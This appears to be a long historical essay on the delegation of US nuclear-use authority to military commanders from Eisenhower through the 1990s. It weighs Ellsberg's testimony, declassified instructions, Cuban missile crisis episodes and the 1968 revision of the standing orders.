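Later evidence supports the top of the chain of delegation that Ellsberg described. *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'* (1977), in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, reports a November 1977 news conference at which he said that Eisenhower gave field commanders authority to order a nuclear attack and that Kennedy and Johnson renewed it. Burr dates the first published reference to the instructions to the early 1980s, and the government released the first papers in 1998. Ellsberg therefore described the arrangement correctly,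 in outline, two decades before anyone could check his account. That is a good reason to take the rest of what he said seriously, though it doesn't prove the rest is true.

Ellsberg also said in 1977 that he had seen an authorization for the Pacific commander in Eisenhower's own handwriting. The State Department has published commanders' instructions only for the Strategic Air, Atlantic and European commands. But Burr's list of authorized commanders names those three "among others", and the Pacific Command was a unified command like the Atlantic one, so Felt, the Pacific commander, very probably had instructions too. Ellsberg's date of 1958 for the delegation is harder to reconcile with the released record, which shows only one standing permission in force then, for air defence.

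Ellsberg is almost the only witness to how authority passed to the lower ranks. When the first papers came out, the Los Angeles Times reported that it was unclear how widely the authority had spread among commanders, and none of the Eisenhower papers released since shows Felt passing it on. Feaver and Geers give the usual count of up to seven three- or four-star commanders with authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. The rules would have let the commander of the Seventh Fleet hold authority if Eisenhower had approved him, but nothing in the released instructions would have covered his subordinates.

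Ellsberg's own papers might have settled some of this. He said in a radio interview, *'Nuclear War Planner' Reflects On The Cold War* (Davies, 2017), that he had copied his notes on nuclear war planning and meant to publish them after the Pentagon Papers. His brother hid them in a rubbish dump, but a tropical storm in 1971 scattered the dump down a hillside. His brother searched for about two years and never found them. Ellsberg's accounts published since then therefore rely largely on memory, checked where possible against declassified documents.

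One document from Felt's headquarters bears on the question. It is part of the general war plan that he issued as commander in chief in the Pacific on 26 January 1961 (CINCPAC 1961). His covering letter makes the plan effective "for execution when and as directed by the Commander in Chief Pacific". This leaves room for him to give the order himself, but he doesn't say on whose authority. The Joint Chiefs set the hour for the strikes that belonged to the national war plan.

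The plan contains one clear case of authority moving down. Once the president had authorized nuclear weapons, the American commander of ground forces in an area could approve low-yield bursts at ground level inside an agreed line. He didn't need to ask Felt unless the fallout would affect another commander's area. This is also sub-delegation, but of a smaller decision, because the ground commander could choose where to use a weapon only after the president had opened nuclear war.

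### The base commander at Kunsan

One of Ellsberg's stories concerns Kunsan, an air base in South Korea close to communist territory. The 1977 report describes a major there who had 12 planes in 1960, each carrying a 1.1-megaton bomb, and who "felt he could order these planes into action" against targets in Russia and China.

Ellsberg gave Davies a more precise and in some ways more alarming account forty years later. The commander believed he could send his planes off if he thought they were in danger. The planes were supposed to fly to a rendezvous, circle there, and come home if no order to attack arrived. Ellsberg asked what the pilots would do if they heard nothing. It would be the first time anyone had sent them there in a serious alarm, and their base might have been destroyed after they left. The commander thought most of them would come back. He added that if one went ahead to attack,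 they might as well all go, because the war would have started.

Felt's plan had a procedure called positive control, under which an operational commander who considered his force "insecure at its base" could launch the alert aircraft before any order to execute the war plan. He had to notify Felt immediately. Each aircraft had a control point on its route, and no pilot could fly past it without an authenticated order. So the commander at Kunsan was roughly right about his power to launch, at least under the 1961 plan, but that plan did not let him order an attack.

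Pilots who heard nothing at the control point were supposed to return to base. The commander expected that some might instead take the silence to mean the base had been destroyed. If one of them flew on, the decision to attack, which the plan reserved for higher authority, would in practice have been made by whichever pilot was most convinced that war had started. Authority could pass down through a loosely read condition because the aircraft carried an unlocked bomb. The evidence for the takeoff rule is good, but no document can confirm what the commander expected, which was the dangerous part. The only source for it is one conversation, which Ellsberg retold many times.

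Ellsberg told Davies that Pacific forces also had no message that could stop crews once they had an authenticated order to attack. Yet Eisenhower's instructions to the Atlantic commander required him to warn his aircrews that he might recall them. The published part of Felt's plan lets commanders withhold some strikes if the execution order specifies this, but it has no procedure for recalling aircraft after that order.

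### Bombs in the hands of pilots

A pilot at Kunsan could disobey the control-point rule only because he had a complete weapon, which he would not have had a few years earlier. On 23 March 1956, the Department of Defense (1956) wrote to Eisenhower to ask for faster emergency transfers of weapons from the Atomic Energy Commission. A practice alert in June 1955 had shown that the existing procedures could cause serious delays. The Department assured Eisenhower that transfer "does not in any way imply authority to use the weapons."

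The distinction was legally sound, but the physical barriers fell quickly. Twelve days later Eisenhower authorized the automatic transfer of the whole stockpile to the military in an emergency. In June the commission agreed that aircraft could carry complete weapons and that military officers could serve as its "custodians", so the military would both guard the bombs for the civilian agency and drop them. These dates come from a summary of the custody question that a White House aide sent to Bundy in 1961. In *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, Belk complained that the summary was a poor way for the commission to make its case.

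In February 1960 Eisenhower ended the automatic transfer and left the decision on each transfer to the Joint Chiefs or someone above them, but by then there was little left to transfer. That November he also let the services use real weapons in exercises, although the commission had recommended dummies because it feared an accidental explosion.

Ellsberg saw the result at Kadena, on Okinawa, in 1959. F-100 fighter-bombers, each with one pilot, stood ready to take off within ten minutes with 1.1-megaton bombs slung underneath. Each pilot had a jeep and driver to rush him back from the base shop or his quarters, so he didn't have to wait near his plane. The pilots practised at least once a day. Ellsberg and the other visitors chose when to hold that day's drill, and ten planes had their engines running within the ten minutes. He estimated that more than a thousand such aircraft stood on airstrips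 and carriers around the Soviet Union and China.

Air-defence fighters carried nuclear weapons over the United States. The Air Force declared the Genie rocket operational on 1 January 1957. According to the National Security Archive, engineers then designed a fifty-pound, fifteen-inch nuclear warhead for the Falcon missile so that the F-102, a single-seat interceptor, could carry it. Eisenhower intended pilots to fire these weapons at incoming bombers on a commander's order, but the weapons would have worked equally well without one.

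Under NATO's sharing arrangements, allied pilots in Europe stood on alert with fighter-bombers carrying American bombs, and the United States kept formal custody by posting guards. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist, toured these bases with a congressional committee in December 1960. He later recalled seeing loaded allied aircraft at the end of a runway, guarded by only one young American sentry, who carried a rifle but had no clear idea what to do if the pilots climbed in. The committee's alarm at what it saw helped to start the American programme of coded locks.

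Concern continued through the Berlin crisis of 1961. According to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, a task force under General Partridge, who had talked freely to *U.S. News and World Report*, found the safeguards on weapons under American control adequate but recommended steps to prevent the seizure of weapons meant for allied forces. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told Kennedy that the task force had not concentrated on weapons security.

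State Department lawyers worried about American units as well. The President and the Bomb's *Atomic Stockpiles Memorandum* (2018) reproduces their July 1961 reaction to a paper by the Joint Chiefs. They inferred from its "general tenor" that unit commanders would use their weapons "almost automatically" when they thought they were under attack, without waiting for the president. The lawyers were interpreting the paper's tone, and their department often disagreed with the military over who should control the bomb, so their reaction is evidence of civilian fears rather than of any unit's plans.

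Several independent sources provide strong evidence that pilots and small units physically held usable weapons. None of them describes a pilot who tried to use one without orders.

### American commanders in October 1962

Feaver and Geers report that during the Cuban missile crisis General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander, "was given prior authority" to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe. They give this one sentence, citing Feaver's earlier book. Norstad also headed the American command in Europe, and the instructions for that post already let him answer a major attack on American forces if he could not reach the president in time. The 1962 authority may have restated that permission, or it may have extended it from American forces to Western Europe as a whole. Either way, it was a formal grant to a commander the instructions already covered, so it does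 not show authority reaching a lower rank than they named. Norstad was also cautious with the discretion he had. When the Joint Chiefs let him decide whether his forces should join the worldwide alert, he consulted the British prime minister and held back.

The rules for Florida allowed only high-explosive weapons. On 27 October, General John Gerhart, who headed North American air defence, cabled the Joint Chiefs to remind them of his standing nuclear authority and ask whether the Florida rules changed it. According to the National Security Archive, they replied that Florida would stay non-nuclear, but that he could use nuclear weapons if a "pattern of actions elsewhere" indicated an attack.

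Gerhart thought it "imperative to use weapons with maximum kill capability" against a raid from Cuba. His 1956 permission arguably let him do so, but he asked anyway. The reply moved authority back up the chain of command, but under its new condition he had to judge what counted as a pattern. Because the cable survives, this is the best-documented case of the crisis.

On the same day, a U-2 reconnaissance plane on an air-sampling flight to the North Pole lost its way and flew over eastern Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and two American F-102s took off from Alaska to protect it. The political scientist Scott Sagan found in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that the F-102s carried nuclear Falcon missiles, because crews had replaced the conventional missiles with them when the alert level rose a few days earlier. The two sides' fighters never met, and the U-2 glided home without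 fuel.

It is far from clear what the pilots could lawfully have done if they had met the Soviet fighters. The air-defence permission covered an air attack over the United States and its coastal zones. It might have stretched to a Soviet fighter that chased the U-2 into Alaska, if one read the condition as loosely as Partridge had in 1957, but it did not cover a fight on the Soviet side of the Bering Strait. No lock would have stopped a pilot from firing there. Nobody had decided to send nuclear weapons towards the Soviet border that day. An alert procedure had put them on the fighters, which were then used for a rescue mission. The pilots' ability to fire nuclear weapons came mostly from a rule built into a plan, and otherwise from having the weapons in their possession. Sagan's evidence on what the fighters carried is good, but any account of what the pilots would have done is guesswork.

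### Soviet commanders in October 1962

Ellsberg told Davies that before Kennedy's speech of 22 October the Soviet leadership had given local commanders authority to use their nuclear weapons. Russian documents published since the 1990s suggest a more complicated arrangement. General Issa Pliyev, who commanded Soviet forces in Cuba, had short-range Luna rockets and cruise missiles with nuclear warheads for use against an invasion. General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the deployment, recalled that in the summer Nikita Khrushchev had told Pliyev he could use the Lunas against a landing if he lost touch with Moscow, almost the same condition Eisenhower had set.

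Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali describe what happened next in *One Hell of a Gamble* (1997). In September the general staff drafted a written version of the permission, but the defence minister didn't sign it. On 22 October, shortly before Kennedy spoke, the leadership ordered Pliyev to prepare to repel an attack without nuclear weapons. On 27 October, Moscow told him categorically not to use nuclear weapons without its approval.

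Authority therefore moved up from Pliyev to his superiors as the crisis got worse, which is the opposite of what Ellsberg describes. The written orders are good evidence for the October ban, but the main evidence for the summer permission is Gribkov's memory, and some historians doubt that Khrushchev ever gave that permission. Pliyev's troops still had the warheads, so the ban would have held during an invasion only if officers under bombardment, perhaps with no radio contact, had chosen to obey it.

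The submarine B-59 is the most famous case and the least certain. It carried one nuclear torpedo. The American destroyers hunting it on 27 October did not know this, and dropped small practice charges to make it surface. In the version Ellsberg gave Davies, the captain and his second in command decided to fire, but Vasily Arkhipov, a more senior officer who happened to be aboard, refused consent and so prevented a world war.

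The story of the order to prepare the torpedo comes mainly from Vadim Orlov, a communications intelligence officer aboard, whose account appeared in Russia in 2002. He described stifling heat, failing batteries and explosions against the hull. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, had no contact with Moscow. He shouted that war might already have started and ordered the torpedo made ready. In Orlov's account, Savitsky then controlled his anger, talked with Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface. Orlov did not describe a formal vote that Arkhipov blocked. Other captains from the same flotilla doubted that Savitsky ever ordered the torpedo prepared.

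In his 1997 account, Arkhipov said the worst moment came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it, shining lights and firing guns. He thought a captain could easily have taken this for an attack and dived to fight.

Witnesses also disagree about the orders. Svetlana Savranskaya's 2005 article, which collects the captains' recollections, reports that using the torpedo required a direct instruction from Moscow, but that some officers remembered looser spoken advice before they sailed. If they remembered correctly, a superior's hint had already weakened the written rule. If not, B-59's frightened captain had a working weapon but no authority to fire it, and came close to deciding that his orders no longer applied. Every account depends on memories recorded more than thirty years later, but all agree that the captain could not ask anyone in Moscow and that only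 people aboard the submarine could have stopped him.

### Where to keep the code

A coded lock looks like a remedy for most of these cases. It would have stopped the pilot at Kunsan who flew past his control point and the allied pilot in Europe who got past the sentry. In 1961 the State Department's lawyers strongly supported such an "interlock", which would let anyone with the key make the weapon usable at once. They especially liked the idea of an electronic version that the president might one day release remotely.

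Crews already used authentication codes, which show a pilot that an order is genuine, but a pilot who ignores his orders can still drop the bomb. A lock keeps the bomb from working until it is opened, so someone has to be able to send the number that opens it.

If the president keeps the only code that unlocks the weapons, commanders can't use their permission to fire when they are cut off from him, which is when it was meant to apply. As Feaver and Geers point out, a commander who is meant to act while cut off can't wait for anyone to send him the means to fire.

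He can give the code to someone lower down, and then it matters how far down. Take Ellsberg's two links, Washington to Hawaii and Hawaii to a base in the western Pacific, and suppose that they fail independently. The chance that the code reaches the base is the chance that every link it must cross is working:

| Where the code is kept | Links it must cross | Each link works 95% of the time | Each link works 50% of the time |
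|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 2 | 90% | 25% |
| Felt's headquarters in Hawaii | 1 | 95% | 50% |
| The base | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Where the code is held hardly matters on an ordinary day, with each link down for a little over an hour, but it matters a great deal after an attack has damaged the links. The only arrangement that always works then is to let the base commander fire without asking anyone. Under that arrangement, the lock still keeps out thieves and disobedient pilots, but it no longer restrains the commander.

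Keeping the lock's code in Hawaii would have matched Eisenhower's instructions best, because it would have let Felt act when cut off from Washington without letting the major at Kunsan act when cut off from Felt. But Ellsberg says that the link from Hawaii to the western Pacific was one of the two links that failed every day, and that the further delegation was meant to cover its failures. Keeping the code in Hawaii would have ended that delegation in practice, even if nobody had withdrawn it on paper.

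A lock also cannot stop the person who holds the code from acting on a misjudgment. If Felt had misread an outage as an attack, he would have entered the right code and the weapons would have worked. In June 1962, four months before the missile crisis, Kennedy ordered locks for the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces, but most of those weapons still had none when the crisis began.

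## Kennedy and Johnson review the instructions, 1961-1968

Kennedy heard two opposite accounts of the advance authorizations within two weeks in January 1961. On January 19, Goodpaster recommended them as protection against surprise. According to the National Security Archive's *Memorandum for Record* (1961), the group also discussed how the emergency procedures would work if something happened during Kennedy's inauguration at the Capitol the next day.

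On January 30, 1961, Bundy sent Kennedy a memorandum titled "Policies previously approved in NSC which need review", according to the State Department's *White House and Interdepartmental Coordination*. He warned that a subordinate commander who faced "a substantial Russian military action" might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative if he could not reach you" (quoted by the National Security Archive).

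Bundy's memorandum went further than the written instructions, which let a commander whose forces were under attack abroad use nuclear weapons against the attackers but not against the Soviet Union. Bundy may have doubted that a nuclear war would stay local once a commander had begun one. Ellsberg had also told him that month that authority in the Pacific had passed to officers far below Felt, though no document released so far shows that this briefing prompted the memorandum.

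### Why Kennedy left the orders alone

Kennedy let the instructions stand, but the released papers don't explain why. He does not seem to have signed anything to continue them, and Burr's 1998 commentary for the National Security Archive says only that he "tacitly reaffirmed" them.

Ellsberg argues in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that Kennedy, a new president who had been a Navy lieutenant in the Second World War, was in a weak political position to overrule Eisenhower, who had commanded the Allied armies in Europe. Burr's commentary focuses on what the instructions said. Presidents thought a crisis over American forces abroad, for instance in Berlin, was one of the most likely ways for a war with the Soviet Union to start, and the instructions told commanders not to attack Soviet territory automatically in such a crisis. On this view, cancelling the instructions would also have removed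 their limits on commanders.

Both explanations are plausible, but neither rests on anything Kennedy is known to have said. A third, inferred from the choice he faced, is that keeping the authority in place required no action, while revoking it would have required another plan for responding to an attack that killed him. The coded locks he ordered in 1962 guarded against firing without permission but did not revoke the permission already given.

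Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, turned against pre-delegation. In January 1963 he told other officials that it was "not in the US interest", because a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. He said only the president should "decide to launch in response to an apparent nuclear attack." The National Security Archive suggests that the Cuban missile crisis may have changed his mind, since the Air Force had blundered by test-firing an intercontinental missile during the crisis. Yet in March 1964 McNamara recommended that Johnson approve an updated version of the same instructions.

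### What Johnson approved in 1964

Johnson learned the details on 4 March 1964, at a meeting with the Joint Chiefs that also dealt with Cuba. The instructions now had a code name, Furtherance. The main record of the briefing is a set of handwritten notes by Johnson's military aide, General Chester Clifton (Burr 2012, *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*). The notes are mostly about which civilian would decide if nobody could find the president. The vice president came first, and if there was no vice president, "then the power is in McNamara's hands."

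The vice presidency had been vacant since Kennedy's death. The Speaker of the House was next in line under the succession law, but Clifton's notes leave him out. Burr explains that Johnson and his advisers assumed that command of nuclear forces passed from the president to the secretary of defense, whatever the law said about the presidency. This may help explain why McNamara accepted in 1964 what he had opposed in 1963, though this is a guess. With the secretary next in line, a general would decide alone only if McNamara was also out of reach. This offered little protection, since one warhead on Washington could have killed both Johnson and McNamara.

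McNamara sent his recommendation on 14 March with one observation, which censors have removed. On 26 March Johnson approved the instructions, which he understood to be "basically the same" as those of Eisenhower and Kennedy. He did not yet know whether they "reflect our coordinated views", and asked Bundy to find out from McNamara and Rusk. Burr can't tell how far the text differed from the 1959 version, because most of it is still secret.

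Six months later, during the election campaign, Bundy wrote the clearest account of what Johnson had approved. *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)* (1964) described four emergencies, which fall into three grades according to what a commander could hit and how hard he first had to try to reach the president.

The lowest grade was defensive use against military targets in the air or at sea, to stop either a nuclear attack coming through air or space or an "imminent" missile attack from the sea. In these cases, a commander who had no time to call the president could act without him.

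The middle grade covered a major assault on major American forces at sea or on foreign soil, and it kept Eisenhower's rule. The commander had to try to reach the president as far as the safety of his command allowed, and he could strike the hostile forces "but not repeat not" the Soviet Union.

The highest grade was a strategic attack on the Soviet Union in retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States. At this grade, commanders had to try to reach the president, with no exception for the safety of their command.

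Bundy noticed that the instructions gave commanders the most latitude for explosions in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas, because Eisenhower had believed that using nuclear weapons against purely military forces was "a very much less serious matter."

That principle covers the damage a weapon does where it explodes, but not the escalation that might follow. Suppose an American commander destroys a Soviet submarine with a nuclear depth charge because he thinks it is about to launch its missiles. If he is wrong, he has killed no civilians, but he has fired the first nuclear weapon of a war under the grade with the weakest duty to consult. The word "imminent" made the decision harder because he had to judge what the submarine's captain was about to do.

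The top grade had a different weakness, because Bundy described only one size of retaliation.

### The denial in Seattle

Bundy prepared this summary because Johnson had just told the public something different. Barry Goldwater, the Republican senator running against him, had suggested letting NATO commanders decide when to use tactical nuclear weapons, shorter-range weapons meant for the battlefield. Johnson replied that there was no such thing as "a conventional nuclear weapon" and that using nuclear weapons was "a political decision of the highest order", according to The Press' *Nuclear Arms* (1964).

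Johnson went further at a dinner in Seattle on 16 September, saying that release would come "by Presidential decision alone" (Johnson, 1964, *Remarks in Seattle on the Control of Nuclear Weapons*). He said that responsibility for the weapons rested "solely with the President", who controlled their use "in all foreseeable circumstances", and that this had been so under four presidents since 1945.

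A lawyer could defend the first phrase, because any commander who fired under Furtherance would have drawn his authority from a decision Johnson had made in March. The words "all foreseeable circumstances" are much harder to defend, since the instructions existed only because officials had foreseen circumstances in which the president would not be in control.

On 22 September, Bundy told the president that Johnson could either keep to the position he had taken in Seattle, which was inaccurate and open "to the charge of deception", or say publicly that presidential instructions already existed for certain "very specialized contingencies". Bundy preferred the second course. In the summary he sent the next day, he suggested that the distinction between defensive and other uses might help with whatever the White House said next.

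Johnson did not correct the record, though Eisenhower could have contradicted him from personal knowledge. The White House took care to approach the former president. On 24 September, Bundy told Johnson by telephone that Goodpaster and General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, would meet Eisenhower about the campaign issue (Miller Center, *Conversation with McGeorge Bundy, September 24, 1964*, 1964).

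His denial hid how close existing policy was to part of Goldwater's idea. As head of the American command in Europe, NATO's supreme commander could already use nuclear weapons against an invading army if he could not reach the president or had no time to try. Goldwater's suggestion, as the newspaper summarized it, had no such conditions, which was an important difference. Voters could not compare the two because they did not know about the existing policy.

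### The change of October 1968

Johnson returned to the instructions in the last months of his presidency. Clark Clifford, McNamara's successor, proposed changes in a memorandum of 25 September 1968 and presented them at a meeting in the Cabinet Room on 14 October.

White House aide Tom Johnson took the notes, published as the National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968). Clifford said the former orders called for "a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China" if anyone attacked the United States. He wanted the response to go to one country or the other. He said an attack might be small-scale or accidental, and "we do not recommend full attack at all times." His second change was to answer a conventional attack with a conventional response, "not nuclear as is now in the plan", and his third was to give commanders two documents instead of one.

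Walt Rostow, Bundy's successor, called the change essential and added, "This was dangerous." Wheeler said he had consulted all the Joint Chiefs and the commanders, and that they recommended approval. The notes record statements from three service chiefs, who all concurred. Johnson authorized the new instructions the next day.

These are brief notes of a short discussion, and they don't quite match Bundy's summary, which named only the Soviet Union as the target of retaliation. Clifford named China as well. Perhaps Bundy left China out for brevity, or perhaps the instructions let a commander set off the general war plan, which covered both countries. Burr leans towards something like the second explanation. The first national war plan had prescribed one massive attack on the whole Soviet bloc, including China, and General David Shoup of the Marine Corps objected that it was "unfair" to strike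 China if China had done nothing. The next version, SIOP-63, let the president hold back the attack on any particular country. Apparently nobody wrote a similar exemption for China into Furtherance, so if Burr is right, the option to hold back an attack depended on a president being alive to use it.

Clifford also said that the old response "was ordered", while Bundy had called it "authorized". An order, unlike an authorization, would not let a commander choose to wait. Burr calls the old response "nearly automatic", which is closer to "ordered". The surviving text is too heavily censored to show whether commanders would have read it as an order.

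Clifford's second change probably removed the permission to use nuclear weapons locally against a conventional assault. The National Security Archive's announcement of the release gives a broader reading, in which the old orders required a full-scale nuclear counterattack even if the first strike was conventional. The notes can be read that way, since Clifford's first point doesn't specify the kind of attack. But the narrower reading better fits both the notes and the 1964 instructions, under which the response to an assault on American forces abroad did not extend to the Soviet Union.

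Even on the narrower reading, this was the largest transfer of authority back to the president since Eisenhower first gave it away. An American general in Germany whose front was collapsing under a tank attack could no longer start a nuclear war by himself. Burr treats the change as a step towards a policy of no first use. The change followed NATO's decision in 1967 to move away from an automatic nuclear reply, and McNamara had privately advised both Kennedy and Johnson against using nuclear weapons first. But the rule covered only commanders acting without the president, so Johnson could still have ordered first use himself.

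The new instructions took effect slowly. The commanders received a briefing on 4 November, and the Joint Chiefs then set a starting date, which is still secret. The second document listed nuclear agreements with other countries, so that a commander could check which allies had a right to be consulted. In the papers, the Pentagon also set out who would inherit the "personal authority" of the heads of the continental air defence, Strategic Air, Pacific and European commands if they were unavailable. This is good evidence that the Pacific commander held such authority by 1968, as Ellsberg had said of his predecessor.

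### One missile launched by accident

Suppose that in 1967 a Soviet crew launches one nuclear missile by mistake. It destroys Washington and kills the president, the vice president, the secretary of defense and the Joint Chiefs. The head of the Strategic Air Command tries every line he has, and nobody answers. Soviet leaders may be desperate to explain, but there may be no one left at the American end of the hot line, the direct link set up in 1963.

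The commander would be right that a nuclear attack had happened, so requiring the proof that Eisenhower had demanded at Newport would not stop him. Under the old orders, as Clifford described them, he would launch everything at the Soviet Union and China. Burr cites an estimate that the plan of the early 1960s would have killed 108 million people in the Soviet Union and 104 million in China. The plan and the numbers had changed by 1967, but on those figures nearly half the dead would have been in China, which had no part in the accident.

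The table separates the two halves of Clifford's first change because they affect this case differently.

| What changed | Old orders | New orders | Effect on the accidental missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target country | Soviet Union and China | One or the other | Spares China |
| Size of response | Full | Limited response allowed | Makes a small reply possible |
| Reply to conventional attack | Nuclear | Conventional | None, because the missile is nuclear |
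| Papers given to commanders | One document | Instructions and a list of agreements | Little, if he retaliates from American soil |

Identifying the attacker would have been fairly easy in this example, because China had tested a nuclear weapon in 1964 but in 1968 still had no missile that could reach Washington from its own territory. An explosion would have been much harder to attribute if radar had not tracked an incoming missile. McNamara had worried about accidental explosions as well as accidental launches, and if an American weapon had exploded by accident, there would have been no attacker to identify.

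Choosing the size of the response is harder, since one explosion might be an accident or the first of several hundred. Under the old orders, the commander was to assume the worst. The new ones let him hold back, but he would have to decide quickly, with no superior to ask, whether more missiles were coming. The notes don't record what Clifford meant by a "limited response", and Burr found no document that explains it. It could have meant a handful of weapons or a few hundred. It is also unclear whether the commander was free to fire nothing, which might have been the best reply to a real accident.

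### Why the rule lasted

Much of the rule's rigidity probably came from the assumption of an all-out attack, though this is an inference. When Eisenhower's officials drafted the first instructions, they had in mind a Soviet strike that killed the leadership and opened a general war, in which a limited reply would have seemed pointless. The rule would have been disastrous after an accident, but it had few faults in the case it was written for. The pairing of China with the Soviet Union may also be left over from the 1950s, since the 1957 authorization referred to a single "Sino-Soviet Bloc" and the two governments were open enemies by 1968.

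Secrecy reduced the number of people who might have noticed. Pre-delegation was so sensitive that even officials writing top secret studies of weaknesses in command and communications could not discuss it, according to Burr. Their studies of what would happen if Washington was destroyed had to leave out the standing orders for that event. Johnson's denial made outside criticism even less likely. If he had taken Bundy's advice in 1964 and admitted that instructions existed, senators and journalists would surely have asked what the instructions told commanders to do, though they might not have got an answer.

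But secrecy can't be the whole explanation. A list of withheld papers in the Johnson Library shows that Rostow and officials at the State and Defense Departments corresponded about Furtherance from 1965 to 1967. People with access were discussing problems with the instructions for up to three years before anyone changed them. The correspondence is still secret, so it is impossible to tell whether they saw the danger early but disagreed about how to fix it, or were occupied with something else.

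Burr links the timing of the change to the balance of forces. During the 1960s the Soviet Union built enough missiles to survive an American attack and retaliate, so a full American response to a small attack would have brought a full Soviet one. That is a convincing reason for the change to come late in the decade, but it doesn't explain why McNamara left office without making it. He had argued for flexible nuclear plans, and in January 1963 he had pointed out the danger of an accident. Burr raises this question but doesn't answer it. The answer might be in McNamara's censored observation of March 1964.

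When the State Department printed its *Notes of Meeting* (1968) in 2002, it kept Rostow's remark that "this was dangerous" but omitted the eight lines in which Clifford described the changes, so readers could not tell what the danger was. The National Security Archive asked for the full text in 2003, and a declassification panel released it in November 2012.

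## After 1968: reported revocation and other answers to the loss of a president

The instructions that Johnson revised in October 1968 are the last whose terms are even partly public. No order ending pre-delegation has been released, so the evidence for when it ended comes from testimony, interviews and footnotes. These point to 1976, 1992 or about 1993, though in 1998 unnamed sources thought pre-delegation had not completely ended.

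### The evidence for an end

Feaver and Geers write that the government "reportedly planned" in 1976 to partly or completely withdraw the advance permissions dating from the 1950s. They cite only Feaver's own book, *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), so their chapter and the book count as one source. "Reportedly" and "planned" both weaken the claim, and Feaver and Geers don't say whether anyone carried out the plan.

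The year is at least plausible, because Congress had begun to ask questions. In 1975 Clement Zablocki, who chaired a House subcommittee preparing hearings on the first use of nuclear weapons, asked who could order it. The Congressional Research Service replied with *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1975). Andrew Mayer, who wrote the section on the United States, could not find out whether any president had delegated the power. The Pentagon told him that "only the President can authorize the use of our nuclear weapons", but an official could have said the same in 1960, when Eisenhower's instructions were in force.

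At the hearings in March 1976, retired Vice Admiral Gerald Miller testified that the head of North American air defence held delegated authority, under severe restrictions. He seriously doubted that Eisenhower had made any wider delegation, but he was wrong. His mistake suggests that a senior officer's denial is weak evidence on this subject, since he had commanded the Sixth Fleet and Eisenhower's rules allowed fleet commanders at that level to hold the authority.

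The best evidence against a complete revocation in 1976 is in Blair's *Loose cannons* (2020). Bruce Blair was a Minuteman missile launch officer in the 1970s and later became a leading scholar of nuclear command. He writes that every president from Eisenhower to Reagan pre-delegated launch authority to senior commanders, who passed it on to admirals and generals, mostly two-star. One of Blair's former superiors became deputy commander of the Strategic Air Command under Reagan. After retiring, he told Blair that he could have ordered an all-out strategic attack at his own discretion. If he remembered correctly, the 1976 plan was partial, never carried out, or later reversed. Ellsberg also writes in *The Doomsday Machine* that the practice continued at least under Jimmy Carter, who took office in 1977.

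The conditions in Blair's account are narrower than Eisenhower's. A commander needed both a loss of contact with the country's leaders and confirmed nuclear strikes by an identified enemy on American or allied territory or forces. That fits the change of 1968, when Johnson removed the authority to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons. Once both conditions were met, senior commanders had "virtually carte blanche authority". Blair counts among them the general aboard the Strategic Air Command's airborne command post, who might be only a brigadier. By this account, the authority had moved below Eisenhower's limit, apparently by design.

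Blair changed his mind about when pre-delegation ended. In Disarmament Diplomacy's *Documents Cast Doubt Over US Nuclear-Use Chain-of-Command* (1998), he thought Eisenhower's precedent had continued "probably to the present time", but said his own evidence stopped with Reagan. By 2020, after long conversations with generals who had held top nuclear posts, he dated the rollback to about 1993, under President Bill Clinton and William Perry. Perry was deputy secretary of defense that year and secretary from 1994, and Blair says Perry confirmed it to him. This claim is stronger than the one about 1976 because it names an official in a position to know, but it still rests on a private conversation, with an approximate date and no supporting document.

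The reported rollback is also hard to reconcile with what unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times in March 1998, that some elements of pre-delegation still existed. The White House would not comment. The rollback may have left those elements in place, or the sources may have had outdated information.

Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons* (2025) concludes that the government eventually eliminated pre-delegation entirely. She suggests that the last formal authority to end was the air-defence commander's, in 1992, a date she takes from Lewis and Tertrais's *The Finger on the Button* (2019). He had been allowed to use low-yield weapons over the United States or Canada after repeated attempts to reach civilian leaders. The Air Force had retired the nuclear Genie rocket in the 1980s, so by 1992 he probably had little or nothing left to fire, and withdrawing the permission would have made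 almost no practical difference. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, which took over Strategic Air Command's nuclear role, told Knight-Boyle that officials had gradually recognized that "the risks outweighed the benefits".

Some military units could still fire nuclear weapons without the president after their permission to do so ended. Ballistic missile submarine crews that had lost contact with national leaders could physically launch until 1997, when the Pentagon finished fitting a coded control device. Blair adds that Clinton and Perry left the authorization and unlock codes dispersed among military posts. A president could therefore restore pre-delegation by changing the orders, without changing the equipment.

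The evidence fits a withdrawal in stages from 1968 to the early 1990s better than a single revocation. Whether any pre-delegation exists today is not public, as Feaver and Geers said in 2017. The Pentagon told Congress in 2024 that the president "remains the sole authority to direct U.S. nuclear employment", but a president with sole authority could still give permission in advance.

A launch order may also contain something close to pre-delegation. According to an article in War on the Rocks, once a president has authorized a limited first strike, the military would have the unlock codes for selected further strikes and could carry out his contingency plan without asking him again. Such a president would at least know which war he was in, whereas Eisenhower signed his instructions without knowing in what war they might be used.

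### Keeping someone able to give the order

Pre-delegation is unnecessary if a person with legal authority stays alive, informed and connected to the forces, but this was hard for a president caught in Washington by an attack. Feaver and Geers quote a 1978 finding by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, that he could command the forces until the attack killed him or try to escape and survive, "but not both".

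**Deciding before the attack lands.** One answer is to make the president's decision fast enough that he gives the order before he dies. The warning satellites of the early 1970s made this possible. Blair sets out the procedure for a Russian launch of intercontinental missiles:

- Within about a minute, satellites detect the launch.
- By the fourth minute, warning teams must report how confident they are that it is a threat.
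- An officer briefs the president in about a minute, and the president then has roughly six minutes to decide.
- The launch order goes out by about the twentieth minute.
- American land-based missiles leave their silos between minutes 22 and 27.
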